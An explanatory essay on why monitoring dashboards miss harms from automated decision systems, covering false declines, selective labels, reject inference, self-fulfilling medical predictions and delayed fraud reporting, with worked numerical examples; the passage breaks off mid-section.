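# Delayed and invisible harms from automated decision systems, and why monitoring dashboards miss them

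## Automated decisions, their errors and what a monitoring dashboard shows

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or a case, or recommends one that a human usually confirms. Banks use them to approve or decline card payments, insurers to process claims, employers to sort job applications, and many American courts to inform decisions about release before trial. The software may be a short formula with a few fixed inputs or a large language model. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), these systems all use patterns in past data to predict something about a person, and an institution acts on the prediction.

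A prediction, the decision based on it and the outcome are separate. A model may estimate that a payment is probably fraudulent, a rule turns that estimate into a refusal, and the outcome is what then happens to the cardholder. Liu and colleagues argue that developers benchmark most of these systems on predictive accuracy, while nobody is accountable for the results in use. Their examples from education suggest that a good prediction does not guarantee a better outcome. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. A study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested little or no effect on students, though it was observational and therefore weaker evidence.

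### Two kinds of error

A system that accepts or refuses cases can accept one it should have refused (a wrong acceptance) or refuse one it should have accepted (a wrong refusal, usually called a false decline in payments). Many systems compute a score and compare it with a threshold, so the operator can reduce one error by allowing more of the other. For example, a stricter threshold stops more fraud but also turns away more honest customers.

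An imaginary card issuer handles 100,000 payments in a day, 100 of them fraudulent. Its system stops 80 of the fraudulent payments but also declines 500 of the 99,900 honest ones, about one in 200. It decides 99,480 payments correctly, which is respectable by most standards, but 500 of its 520 errors are wrong refusals, and 86% of its 580 declines affect honest customers. This pattern is common wherever a system is meant to catch something rare, because even a small error rate affects many people when it applies to a very large honest majority.

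Cardholders later find and dispute most of the 20 fraudulent payments that got through, and the issuer refunds the money. Each dispute records an amount, a date and a transaction number. A dispute is an example of an outcome label, a later fact that shows whether a decision was right.

The 500 refused payments leave no comparable record. No money moved, so the customer has no charge to dispute and the issuer has no loss to book. The issuer gave up a fee and perhaps some of the customer's future business, but accountants do not record those. Similarly, when an employer rejects a job applicant, neither of them learns how well she would have done the job.

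This is only a tendency. A patient whose insurer denies a claim usually knows about it and may appeal, and some cardholders never notice a small fraudulent charge. Whether the organisation learns of an error depends largely on whether somebody knows of it, has a reason to report it, and can do so through a channel that the organisation records. Wrong acceptances tend to cost the organisation money directly, which gives somebody a reason to report them.

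### What each layer of a dashboard measures

A dashboard is a regularly updated set of measures that an organisation uses to monitor a deployed system. Its contents vary, but most fall into four layers.

| Layer | Typical measures | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime and speed | Response time, failed requests, memory use | Is the system running and replying in time? |
| Input data | Missing values, wrong formats, shifts in the distribution of an input | Do today's cases resemble the ones the model learned from? |
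| Model accuracy | Share of correct predictions, share of fraud caught | Where the outcome is known, was the prediction right? |
| Business totals | Approval rate, fraud losses, revenue, customers lost | How is the organisation doing overall? |

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers and other publications, sorts monitoring into similar groups and adds one for concerns such as fairness, safety and privacy.

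Measures of uptime and speed are available quickly and are nearly complete, because almost every request leaves a technical trace. But they are the least informative about whether a decision was right. A system can stay available and return valid replies while its decisions get worse. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) calls these cases silent failures, since the software raises no error.

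The input layer mostly looks for drift, a change in the distribution of the data since training or some other reference period. A common tool is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether the largest gap between two cumulative distributions is bigger than expected by chance. If the share of payments made abroad jumps in July, the test may raise an alarm even if the only cause is the holidays. More important here, a system that has refused the same sort of honest customer since launch produces no drift, because nothing has changed.

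To measure accuracy, the issuer needs to know how each payment turned out, and it knows this only for the 99,420 payments it accepted, a situation researchers call selective labels. The system was right on 99.98% of those payments, but that figure excludes the 500 payments it wrongly refused. Hospitals can be better placed, because they can establish whether a patient had sepsis whether or not the software raised an alert. This allowed outside researchers, whose study Liu and colleagues cite, to find that the widely used Epic Sepsis Model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients.

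Business totals come closest to what the organisation cares about, but they are hard to trace to any single decision. Revenue also changes with prices, seasons and competitors. Totals record only what happened with the system in place, and judging the system requires comparing that with what would have happened without it. Liu and colleagues adopt the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for that alternative, which might be manual rules or staff judgment.

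### What organisations track

Three recent studies of monitoring practice come from overlapping teams at Monash and Deakin universities in Australia, so they are not fully independent. One of them, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, recruited through social media, direct messages and a paid panel. Of these, 77% monitored their systems in production, and they mainly watched model performance, response time, computing resource use and drift. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues, which found that most models in production went unmonitored. People who volunteer for a survey about monitoring may well monitor more than most, which could explain part of the difference.

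About three quarters of the respondents who monitored their systems had encountered a problem in production, compared with fewer than half of those who did not. Larger and more troublesome systems may be more likely to be monitored, or people who don't monitor may find fewer of the problems they have. Sixty percent of respondents said that they detect and fix a problem within two days, and only 12% said they needed more than a week, but these answers cover only problems that somebody noticed.

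Few respondents complained about missing outcome labels. Poor data quality and missing labels together made up 8% of the answers about the difficulties of monitoring, and the authors concluded that neither was a major concern. This finding deserves some caution because only 34% of participants, about 31 people, answered the question, and many respondents worked on products that do not accept or refuse anybody. They may have had plenty of labels, or they may not have noticed that a measure was missing because their dashboards had never contained it.

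The literature has a similar gap. In the 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues, only eight of the 136 publications made monitoring with few or no labels an explicit goal. Nearly half described methods that need no labels. Some of these methods track the model's confidence in its own predictions, and others run a second model alongside and count disagreements. Both confidence and disagreement are proxy measures, which are quick to observe and stand in for the result that matters. They can miss errors because a model can be confident in a wrong prediction, and two models that learned from the same records can make the same mistake.

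Only one of the 136 publications monitored business value and user engagement, with measures such as the share of users who stay. The reviewers suggest that other researchers may have thought these things straightforward to measure. Counting the users who leave is straightforward, but it is harder to find out which of them left because of the system.

The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues covers 94 sources, including 39 websites of monitoring tools, and divides a system into five parts: data preparation, the model, any AI agents built on it, the computing infrastructure, and the application or business that uses the output. No source covered monitoring for all five parts, and only eight covered four. The properties that sources tracked most often included speed, errors, cost, drift in inputs and predictions, and the safety of outputs. Fifteen sources reported late or missing labels as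 a difficulty, and eight offered ways to address it. Ten reported difficulty connecting technical measures to business results, and three offered ways to address that.

Even the methods that exist are seldom proven to work. Of 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation and nine reported one in live production. A marketing or finance department may still follow customer departures closely, in reports that the team behind the model never opens, so these findings do not show that companies ignore their customers. But unless someone links those reports to the record of decisions, neither the department nor the model's team can tell whether a refusal was connected to a departure.

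### One declined payment

An example from the invented issuer shows how the connection gets lost. A cardholder on holiday orders hiking boots for $240 from an online shop she has never used, on a phone she bought the week before. When the shop's request reaches the issuer, the model combines the amount, shop, device and location into a fraud score of 83 out of 100. The threshold is 80, so the system wrongly declines the payment in a fraction of a second.

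The dashboard shows a normal response time and inputs within their usual range. The issuer also keeps a running total of "fraud prevented", which includes the value of every declined payment. The mistaken decline immediately adds $240 to that total, so the error is recorded as a success.

An outcome label would correct the entry, but because the payment did not go through, the issuer never records whether it would have led to a dispute. To fill this gap, the fraud team counts the declined customers who phone to complain within two days. This proxy is easy to collect and useful, since a sudden jump in calls probably means that something has broken. But it misses our cardholder, who does not phone and instead pays for the boots with a card from another bank.

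Three weeks later she calls about a lost PIN and mentions the declined payment in passing, and the agent notes this in her customer record. The note is close to an outcome label, but it arrives after the monthly fraud report, and nobody goes back to subtract the $240 from the total. Label delay is the time between a decision and the arrival of its outcome label. It also affects payments that the issuer accepts, because a cardholder may not dispute a fraudulent charge until she reads her statement.

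Over the following months she uses the other card more and more, and eleven months after the purchase she closes her account. On the closing form, she ticks "better rates elsewhere" as her reason. The other card does charge less, but that is not the whole reason she left. The issuer correctly counts her in its attrition rate, the share of customers who leave in a given period, but it attributes her departure to price, so its managers discuss interest rates.

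### Delayed harm and invisible harm

Delayed harm is harm that the organisation eventually sees and can tie to the decision that caused it. Invisible harm is harm that the organisation never ties to the decision, even if it sees the loss itself. The issuer accurately counted the closed account but had nothing linking the closure to the failed payment for a pair of boots. "Invisible" here means invisible to the organisation, since the cardholder knew that her payment had failed.

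Public records of harm from AI also miss some cases. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, draws on the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection that has gathered more than 1,200 incidents since November 2020. Her analysis counts a case as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the harm. This rule is reasonable because it excludes unrelated harms, but it also excludes harms whose link to a system nobody has established. The database also relies on press reports, which favour striking cases, and Hoffmann notes that many harms never occur as separate incidents. A small number of wrong refusals in such a collection is therefore weak evidence that few occur.

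One system can produce both delayed and invisible harms. At the issuer, the harm from fraud on accepted payments is mostly delayed. Disputes arrive over the following weeks and improve the estimate of each day's accuracy. The harm from wrong refusals is largely invisible, and waiting longer reveals little more of it. A single refusal can cause both kinds of harm. For example, a customer might complain a month later, get an apology, and leave the following year, with the issuer recording price as the reason.

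To measure delayed harm, the issuer can wait or estimate the final figure from the disputes that have already arrived. To measure invisible harm, it has to collect information that its ordinary operations do not produce, for instance by investigating a random sample of declined payments. The two are easy to confuse because a chart of fraud losses looks complete after the two months it takes to fill in, even though it covers only the payments the issuer accepted.

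## How a decision can hide or change the outcome that would prove it wrong

When an issuer declines a payment, nobody finds out whether that payment would have led to a dispute. If a doctor withholds treatment because a model predicts an early death, and the patient then dies, the death may be partly a result of the prediction. In both cases, the records can make a harmful decision look correct.

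### Selective labels, stated exactly

Let D be the decision on a payment and Y its outcome label, with Y = 1 if the payment is fraudulent. Under selective labels, the issuer sees Y only when D = accept. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, write the recorded label as equal to the true one after an acceptance and as a blank after a refusal. The true rate of fraud is a weighted average of two rates:

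P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | accept) × P(accept) + P(Y = 1 | decline) × P(decline)

The vertical bar means "given". The issuer knows how many payments it accepted and declined and, once the disputes have arrived, the fraud rate among those it accepted, but it does not know P(Y = 1 | decline), the fraud rate among those it declined. Because it declines payments that look suspicious, P(Y = 1 | accept) differs from P(Y = 1), the fraud rate among all payments. If it declined payments at random, the fraud rates among accepted and declined payments would be about the same. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. Chen and colleagues show that a model's error rate on labelled cases need not approach its error rate on all cases, however large the sample grows.

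Suppose that an issuer handles 100,000 payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and is choosing between a loose and a strict threshold.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Payments declined | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Fraudulent payments declined | 800 | 900 |
| Legitimate payments declined | 700 | 3,100 |
| Fraud among accepted payments | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Correct decisions, all payments | 99.1% | 96.8% |

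The issuer's dashboard can show only one error rate, fraud among accepted payments, and the strict threshold halves it. But wrong refusals rise from 700 to 3,100, and total errors from 900 to 3,200. For each additional fraud it stops, the issuer refuses 24 more honest payments.

That could still be worthwhile. If the average fraud costs $300, stopping 100 more saves $30,000, which outweighs the harm as long as each of the 2,400 extra wrong refusals costs less than $12.50. But the issuer can't make this comparison because its records don't show how many extra refusals were wrong.

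The approval rate would fall from 98.5% to 96.0%, and an attentive manager might ask why, but the same fall would occur if criminals had attempted 2,500 more frauds and the system had stopped them all. Without an assumption about the declined payments, the issuer knows only that it wrongly declined between 0 and 1,500 under the loose threshold and between 0 and 4,000 under the strict one, so the operator of a stricter system knows less about its errors.

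### Verification bias and reject inference

Doctors met this problem long before machine learning. Researchers measure how well a quick test detects a disease by comparing its results with those of a definitive examination, such as a biopsy. Biopsies are unpleasant, so doctors mostly perform them on patients whose quick test was positive. The resulting distortion in the test's measured accuracy is called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) traces work on it back to papers from 1978 and 1983.

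Suppose 100 patients have a disease and 70 of them test positive. Doctors biopsy all 70, plus one in ten of the patients who test negative, and so find three of the 30 cases that the test missed. The test appears to have caught 70 of 73 cases, or 96%, when it really caught 70%. If the doctors picked the negative patients at random, they can correct this by multiplying the three missed cases by ten, which gives about 30. But if they picked the patients who looked ill, they might find 15 of the 30. Multiplying by ten would then give 150 missed cases, five times the true number.

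Hospital records can also fill in missing outcomes by default. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study data in which patients with no test result count as healthy. They note that doctors test women too rarely for cardiovascular disease. A model trained on such records may therefore recommend testing women less often than men, which would lead to even fewer diagnoses among women. The "fraud prevented" total in the previous section treats missing outcomes the opposite way, counting every declined payment as fraud.

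Lenders face the same gap, since they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Some build and evaluate their models only on the loans they granted, which credit specialists call the "known good-bad" approach. Others use reject inference, which estimates the missing outcomes of rejected applicants and includes them in the analysis. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) lists reweighting and extrapolation among the methods of reject inference. Reweighting gives extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones, while extrapolation fits a model to the accepted applicants and uses its predictions as the missing outcomes.

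Coston and colleagues found that extrapolation could produce smaller disparities between groups than reweighting. But their method assumes that the recorded features capture everything that influenced both the lending decision and repayment, and ordinary lending records are seldom enough to check this.

### Why reweighting fails

Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical files, with the same income, debts and credit history. The lender accepted 20 of them and rejected 80, and 18 of the 20 repaid. Reweighting uses each accepted applicant to represent four rejected ones, which implies that 72 of the 80 would have repaid.

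This works if only chance separated the 20 from the 80. But perhaps the loan officer accepted the 20 because each brought a letter from an employer, and nobody entered the letters in the database. Of the 80 applicants without a letter, only 40 might have repaid. Reweighting then overstates the number of wrong refusals by 32, and no calculation on the database can reveal the mistake. If the officer's unrecorded reasons had instead led him to accept worse borrowers, reweighting would understate the number.

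Chen and colleagues express this with X, the features in the records, and U, the features only the decision-maker saw. An analyst could correct the bias by adjusting for both, but U is missing from the data. Statisticians call outcomes hidden this way "missing not at random", and recovering them generally requires another source of information.

Reweighting can fail even when the operator of a fully automated system stores every input that the software used, because it also requires that every sort of case had some chance of acceptance, a condition called positivity or overlap. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this condition often fails under selective labels even if everything is recorded. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial,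 so the data may contain no released defendants who resemble them. Similarly, if the issuer declines every payment with a fraud score above 80, it has no accepted payments above 80 to reweight.

Estimates can be unreliable even when every applicant has some chance of acceptance. If the lender accepts one in a hundred applicants of some type, each one accepted has to represent 99 others, and the estimate depends on a handful of people. Chang and Wiens show that the variance of such estimates grows as the probability of a label approaches zero or one, as it does with sharp cut-offs. An operator can restore some overlap by accepting a few cases it would otherwise refuse.

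De-Arteaga and colleagues propose an easier method. When experts almost always refuse a certain kind of case, the researchers treat the refusal as correct and record it as the outcome. They tested this on the first referral for each of 47,305 children in data from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. If a call had less than a 5% estimated chance of investigation, they recorded it as one that would not have ended with the child's removal from home. This made no difference to overall performance on the real data, probably because few calls fell below 5%. In a partly simulated version of the data, the method corrected a model that performed badly on cases the experts confidently and correctly dismissed.

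The remedy is reasonable when experts agree for good reasons. But if every expert makes the same wrong refusal, that error enters the data as a correct decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave misconceptions and biases shared among experts to future work.

### Lenient and strict judges

Computer scientists took up the problem under its present name in 2017, when Lakkaraju and colleagues studied American bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases him. According to Chen and colleagues, the 2017 researchers made use of the fact that courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random and that some judges are more lenient than others.

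The comparison, called contraction, works roughly as follows. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants, and the lenient judge releases 90 while the strict judge releases 80. The analyst starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are on record, and has an algorithm pick ten more people to detain. The analyst then compares reoffending among the remaining 80 with reoffending among the strict judge's 80. Using this method, the researchers found that algorithms could do better than some judges. The comparison does not require guessing anyone's missing outcome, but it provides no information about the ten people the lenient judge detained.

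Chen and colleagues treat the idea more formally, using the assignment of a judge as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. They find that this recovers a model's true error rate only if, among defendants with the same records, how much the choice of judge affects a person's release is unrelated to that person's risk of reoffending. They consider this condition too strict for many real cases, and without it their method gives a range for the error rate instead of a single figure.

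An institution that replaces its staff with one automated system may also lose the variation the method depends on. If every applicant faces the same model and threshold, no lenient decision-maker accepts extra borderline applicants whose outcomes could then be observed. Past human decisions may still help, but they come from a different process. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a similar difficulty for software that advises human decision-makers. The data available for judging a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

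### Heart attacks and electrocardiograms

Selective labels leave a gap in the evidence, and they can also make a model rank people in the wrong order while it scores well on every labelled case. Schubert and colleagues show this with the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that doctors use to look for blocked arteries. Some blockages show clearly on an ECG, but others leave no trace. Doctors confirm a blockage with catheterisation, an invasive examination they reserve for patients they already suspect of having one.

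In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs, 50 have a dangerous blockage that the ECG cannot reveal. Doctors notice other signs, such as severe pain or an abnormal blood test, and examine 40 of the 50, along with 40 of the 950 healthy patients. Half of the examined patients are therefore ill, compared with about 1% of the 920 who were not examined. Doctors also examine most patients with alarming ECGs and find disease in, say, 35% of them. A model trained only on the ECGs and results of examined patients will correctly learn that, among these patients, a normal ECG goes with a higher risk (50% against 35%). If a hospital applies the model to everyone else, it will wrongly rank patients with normal ECGs as higher risk than those with alarming ones.

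Using records from an urban American hospital, Schubert and colleagues adapted three existing ECG models to predict which catheterised patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. They measured success with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had either procedure in that time gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

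Among catheterised patients, the three models had AUCs between 0.740 and 0.770. The researchers also tested the models on a much larger group, covering 65,854 hospital visits, who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. For this group, they checked the models' scores against deaths and other major cardiac events in the following 30 days. The AUCs were between 0.381 and 0.478, so the patients the models ranked as safer tended to have more of these events.

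This comparison changes both the patients and the outcome, and a cardiac event within 30 days is only a rough sign that doctors missed a blockage. But an ECG can help predict that outcome. Models trained at a Chinese hospital to detect heart attacks that usually show on an ECG scored between 0.680 and 0.709 on the same events in the same untested patients. A model trained to detect unstable angina, which may not show on an ECG, scored 0.310.

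Selective testing may not fully explain that last figure. In the Chinese data, the patients without unstable angina included patients with heart attacks, so the model could partly have learned to give heart-attack patterns a low score. Among catheterised patients, it also tended to give lower scores to those who had cardiac events, with an AUC of 0.402. The evidence for a reversal is therefore good, but it is less certain how much of the reversal selective testing caused.

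The researchers' simulation isolates the mechanism better because they knew the truth about every simulated patient. A model trained on tested patients had an AUC of 0.378 among the untested. Reweighting by the model's inputs did not change this. When the researchers reweighted by the true probability of testing, which also depended on a clinical sign missing from those inputs, the AUC rose to 0.638. A real hospital would not know that probability. In the simulation, the reversal appeared only when testing was selective and a large enough share of the disease could not be detected from the model's inputs.

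### Retraining on accepted cases

Retraining a model on recent data, which operators often do in the hope of correcting its mistakes, can reinforce them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example. In lending terms, there are two types of applicant, one making up 90% of the population and the other 10%, and every applicant would repay. The starting model slightly favours the smaller type and accepts nobody else. All the accepted borrowers repay, so the new data contain no evidence of a mistake, and retraining makes the model's preference as strong as its settings allow. The lender continues to refuse 90% of the applicants who would repay.

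Real applicants are never this uniform, but the example proves that retraining on accepted cases alone is not guaranteed to approach the right model. Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming the worst about rejected applicants within known limits. If outside knowledge puts a group's repayment rate between 60% and 80%, training penalises the model based on its worst possible performance within that range. They prove that a model updated this way stays within a bounded distance of the model that complete labels would produce. The bound loosens as the lender rejects more applicants or knows less about them.

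A fairness dashboard has the same blind spot. One common measure, equality of opportunity, compares the share of qualified applicants a lender accepts in each of two groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that a lender who computes it from accepted applicants alone will always find a gap of zero. Everyone in that sample was accepted, so the share is 100% in both groups, however many qualified applicants the lender turned away.

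Filling in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions replaces this false zero with an error that is harder to notice. Valdrighi and colleagues examine a simpler measure, the difference between two groups in the share of people able to repay. They show that its error depends on each group's rejection rate multiplied by the average prediction error among its rejected members. Suppose the predictions understate repayment by 10 percentage points among rejected people in both groups. If the lender rejects 40% of one group and 10% of the other, its estimate of the share able to repay will be 4 points too low for the first group and 1 point too low for the second. This error would make the groups appear 3 points apart even if they were equally creditworthy.

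### Predictions that come true because somebody acted on them

The cases so far involved outcomes that nobody observed. A hospital usually observes what happens to its patients, whatever it decided about them, but the decision may have changed the outcome. A prediction is self-fulfilling when it leads to actions that make it come true. For example, a lender that charges more to borrowers it considers risky also makes their loans harder to repay.

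van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, illustrate this with a hypothetical cancer clinic. The clinic wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy that will not help them. It builds a model that predicts survival from the speed of tumour growth, and it reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the longest expected survival, who have slow-growing tumours. The model is accurate, because fast-growing tumours do kill sooner. However, they also respond better to radiation. The clinic therefore withdraws treatment from the patients it would have helped and continues to treat those who gain little. Patients with fast-growing tumours now die even earlier, and the model separates the two groups better than before.

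The example is invented, but doctors do use prognostic scores, such as the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. This use is not necessarily harmful, since withholding a burdensome treatment is right when the treatment would fail. But doctors cannot tell from an accurate prognosis alone whether the treatment would fail.

Suppose a dashboard tracks the AUC of a model that flags 100 of 200 patients as likely to die. Under the old policy, all 200 receive a treatment, and 40 flagged and 20 unflagged patients die. The AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one patient who died and one who survived, in which the model ranks the patient who died as higher risk, with ties counted as half. The 60 deaths and 140 survivors make 8,400 pairs. In 3,200 of them only the patient who died was flagged, and in 4,000 both patients or neither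 were flagged, which is a tie. The AUC is therefore (3,200 + 2,000) / 8,400, or about 0.62.

The hospital then stops treating flagged patients, and 60 of them die instead of 40. Deaths among the others stay at 20. The 80 deaths and 120 survivors now make 9,600 pairs, of which the model ranks 4,800 correctly and ties 4,000. With each tie counted as half, the AUC rises to 6,800 / 9,600, or about 0.71. Someone who watched only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved, even though 20 more people died.

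The hospital also counts its deaths, so it might notice 80 instead of 60. But it would have to rule out other explanations, such as a sicker group of patients that year. It might also check calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual rates. If the model gave flagged patients a 40% risk, a death rate of 60% would show that something had changed. The usual response to poor calibration is to update the model. The new version would predict 60% for flagged patients, match the data perfectly and keep its AUC of 0.71, but its predictions would now include the deaths caused by the harmful policy.

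van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result about calibration. If a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it for treatment decisions, it has been useless for those decisions, because the outcomes of patients with the same characteristics have not changed. A perfect calibration chart is therefore a poor goal for a system whose purpose is to change outcomes.

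### Warnings that prevent the event they predict

Suppose instead that nobody received the treatment at first, and that the hospital starts giving it to the 100 flagged patients. Deaths among them fall from 40 to 20, the same number as among the unflagged. The AUC drops from 0.62 to 0.5, so the flag now appears no better than chance, even though it led to treatment that saved 20 lives. The share of flagged patients who die also halves, so more of the warnings look like false alarms. A hospital that judged the model by either figure might switch it off.

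A change in AUC can mean benefit or harm, depending on who received treatment before and who receives it now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out all the combinations for a simplified setting in which one yes-or-no feature divides the patients and the old policy treated either everybody or nobody.

| Old policy | New policy based on the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
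| Treat nobody | Treat high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everybody | Treat high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat nobody | Treat low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everybody | Treat low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The table leaves out cases in which the new policy did not affect outcomes. It also doesn't cover most real hospitals, since doctors usually treated some patients and not others before the model arrived. It is useful as a counterexample to the belief that a stable or rising AUC after deployment is reassuring. The researchers also varied the size of the treatment effect and other quantities within ranges they considered reasonable. Harmful self-fulfilling predictions appeared even when the treatment helped patients on average, and in some of these cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

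Accuracy before deployment does not protect against harm either. A model can pass validation at several hospitals and still lead to worse treatment, because harm depends on whether the patients who gain or lose treatment benefit from it, not on how well the model predicted outcomes in historical data. A model trained only to predict outcomes under the old policy is not designed to estimate that benefit.

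### Monitoring a model that alters treatment

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines how a hospital could monitor such a model after deployment. The model in its example predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned readmission within 30 days of discharge. A doctor who sees the prediction can schedule a follow-up appointment within five days or discharge the patient without one. The model gives a separate risk for each choice.

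Two standard measures are the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who return, and the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not. If doctors give follow-up mainly to flagged patients and it works, fewer of them return, so the positive predictive value falls even though the model has not become worse. The negative predictive value tends to look better than it should. Feng and colleagues call using these measures directly "naive monitoring".

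To correct them, a hospital has to estimate what would have happened if every patient had received the same care. One method weights each patient by the inverse of the probability of receiving the care they got. If only one in five patients of a certain kind goes without follow-up, each patient who goes without it counts five times when the hospital estimates the risk without follow-up. The hospital can know these probabilities exactly if it assigns follow-up partly at random. Otherwise it must estimate them from doctors' ordinary decisions.

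Feng and colleagues combine these two sources of data with three things a hospital might check, which gives six options.

| What the hospital checks | Assumptions with randomised follow-up | Assumptions with ordinary records | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values stay above a minimum | Every patient has some chance of either choice | The same, and no unrecorded reasons for treatment that also affect readmission | Can miss a decline in one group |
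| Predictive values stay above a minimum in chosen groups | Every patient has some chance of either choice | The same, and no such unrecorded reasons | Works well only if the hospital chose the right groups |
| Predicted risks are not too extreme for any group | None beyond the randomisation | No such unrecorded reasons | Harder to interpret, and sensitive to flaws present from the start |

With ordinary records, the hospital must also spend a period studying how doctors respond to the model before it can begin the checks on predictive values. The check for extreme predictions does not need this period because it uses no inverse weights. It compares each prediction with the result under the care that the patient actually received.

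In simulations of twelve scenarios, Feng and colleagues introduced a sudden change in patients' risk and recorded how quickly each method raised an alarm. The naive method was the fastest when risk changed for the whole population, but partly because the positive predictive value had already dropped when the model went into use. In other scenarios it was among the slowest. Of the six corrected options, the check for extreme predictions was consistently the most likely to detect the change.

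Randomisation did not always speed up detection. It helped when the change affected risk with follow-up, because random assignment produced more cases with follow-up than ordinary care did, but it slowed detection when the change affected risk without follow-up. The third check worked about equally well with either data source, and Feng and colleagues concluded that checking for extreme predictions with ordinary records was reasonable in their example, though a hospital might have to recalibrate the model first.

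This recommendation works only if all the reasons for treatment are recorded. If a doctor schedules follow-up because a patient seems confused about her medicines, and nobody writes that down, the patients with follow-up will differ from those without in a way the hospital cannot correct for. This is the same problem as the employer's letter, and the hospital cannot detect it from ordinary records. The recommendation also requires that every patient have some chance of either choice. That becomes harder to achieve as the model improves, because doctors who trust an accurate model will follow it almost every time, leaving few patients who received the alternative.

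Feng and colleagues list further effects that their six options were not designed to handle. Emergency doctors may be more likely to readmit a patient because the model once classified her as high-risk, so the prediction influences its own outcome label. Patients may also leave a hospital because of how it uses the model, and their later admissions elsewhere may never reach the first hospital's records.

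All six options test whether the predictions are right, but they don't measure whether patients are better off. In the cancer clinic, a model that correctly predicted survival both with and without radiotherapy would have passed these tests and shown doctors which patients stood to benefit. But the clinic could still have ignored the difference between the two forecasts and treated the patients with the best outlook. Feng and colleagues note that to measure how the model and its use together affect patients, a hospital would need a different randomised design, such as one that compares care with the model to care without it.

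## Outcomes that arrive weeks or months after the decision

Many outcomes arrive late but are not altered by the decision. Cardholders, for example, may take weeks to report a fraudulent charge. Solozobov (2026) writes in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that payment companies commonly use observation windows of 120 days or more to evaluate a fraud model, but cites no source for the figure.

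Loan outcomes take longer to appear. Lenders commonly treat a loan as in default once a payment is 90 days overdue. If a borrower's first instalment is due on 1 February and she never pays anything, the lender still won't count the loan as a default until May. Many borrowers who default keep up their payments for a year or more first, so a lender may have granted thousands more loans by the time it can judge the early ones.

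### Why the newest month looks better than it is

A fraud chart usually divides the number of reported frauds by the number of accepted payments. A fraudulent payment counts as legitimate until somebody reports it. People have had the least time to report fraud from recent months, so those months contain the most frauds still counted as legitimate payments.

Suppose that 1% of the payments an issuer accepts are fraudulent. Cardholders report 40% of these frauds within 30 days, 70% within 60, 90% within 90 and all of them within 120. In May the fraud rate doubles to 2%. The table gives the values on the issuer's chart at the end of June, assuming that all payments in a month are equally old.

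| Month | Age in days | Share of frauds reported | True fraud rate | Rate on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 150 | 100% | 1% | 1.00% |
| February | 120 | 100% | 1% | 1.00% |
| March | 90 | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
| April | 60 | 70% | 1% | 0.70% |
| May | 30 | 40% | 2% | 0.80% |

The chart shows less fraud in May than in January, although May actually had twice as much. If the issuer had installed a new model in March, its managers might credit the model with the apparent drop.

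The correction is simple. Let F(a) be the share of frauds that cardholders have reported by age a, which the issuer can calculate from older, fully reported months. Then:

estimated fraud rate = reported fraud rate / F(a)

For May this gives 0.80% / 0.40 = 2%, and for April 0.70% / 0.70 = 1%. The issuer can also compare months at the same age. The chart showed 0.40% for April thirty days after that month ended, so May's 0.80% at the same age is clearly worse.

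The correction magnifies chance variation. In a small category with 1,000 payments in May, the issuer would expect eight reports within 30 days but could easily get five or eleven, which would make the corrected estimate about 1.3% or 2.8% instead of 2%. For payments only a few days old, when perhaps 2% of the reports have arrived, each report counts as 50 frauds.

### When reporting speeds up or slows down

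The correction assumes that cardholders report fraud as quickly as they used to. Suppose the fraud rate stayed at 1% in May, but the issuer added a button to its app for disputing a charge with one tap. If customers now report 80% of frauds within 30 days, the chart shows 0.80% and the correction gives 2%, which is a false alarm.

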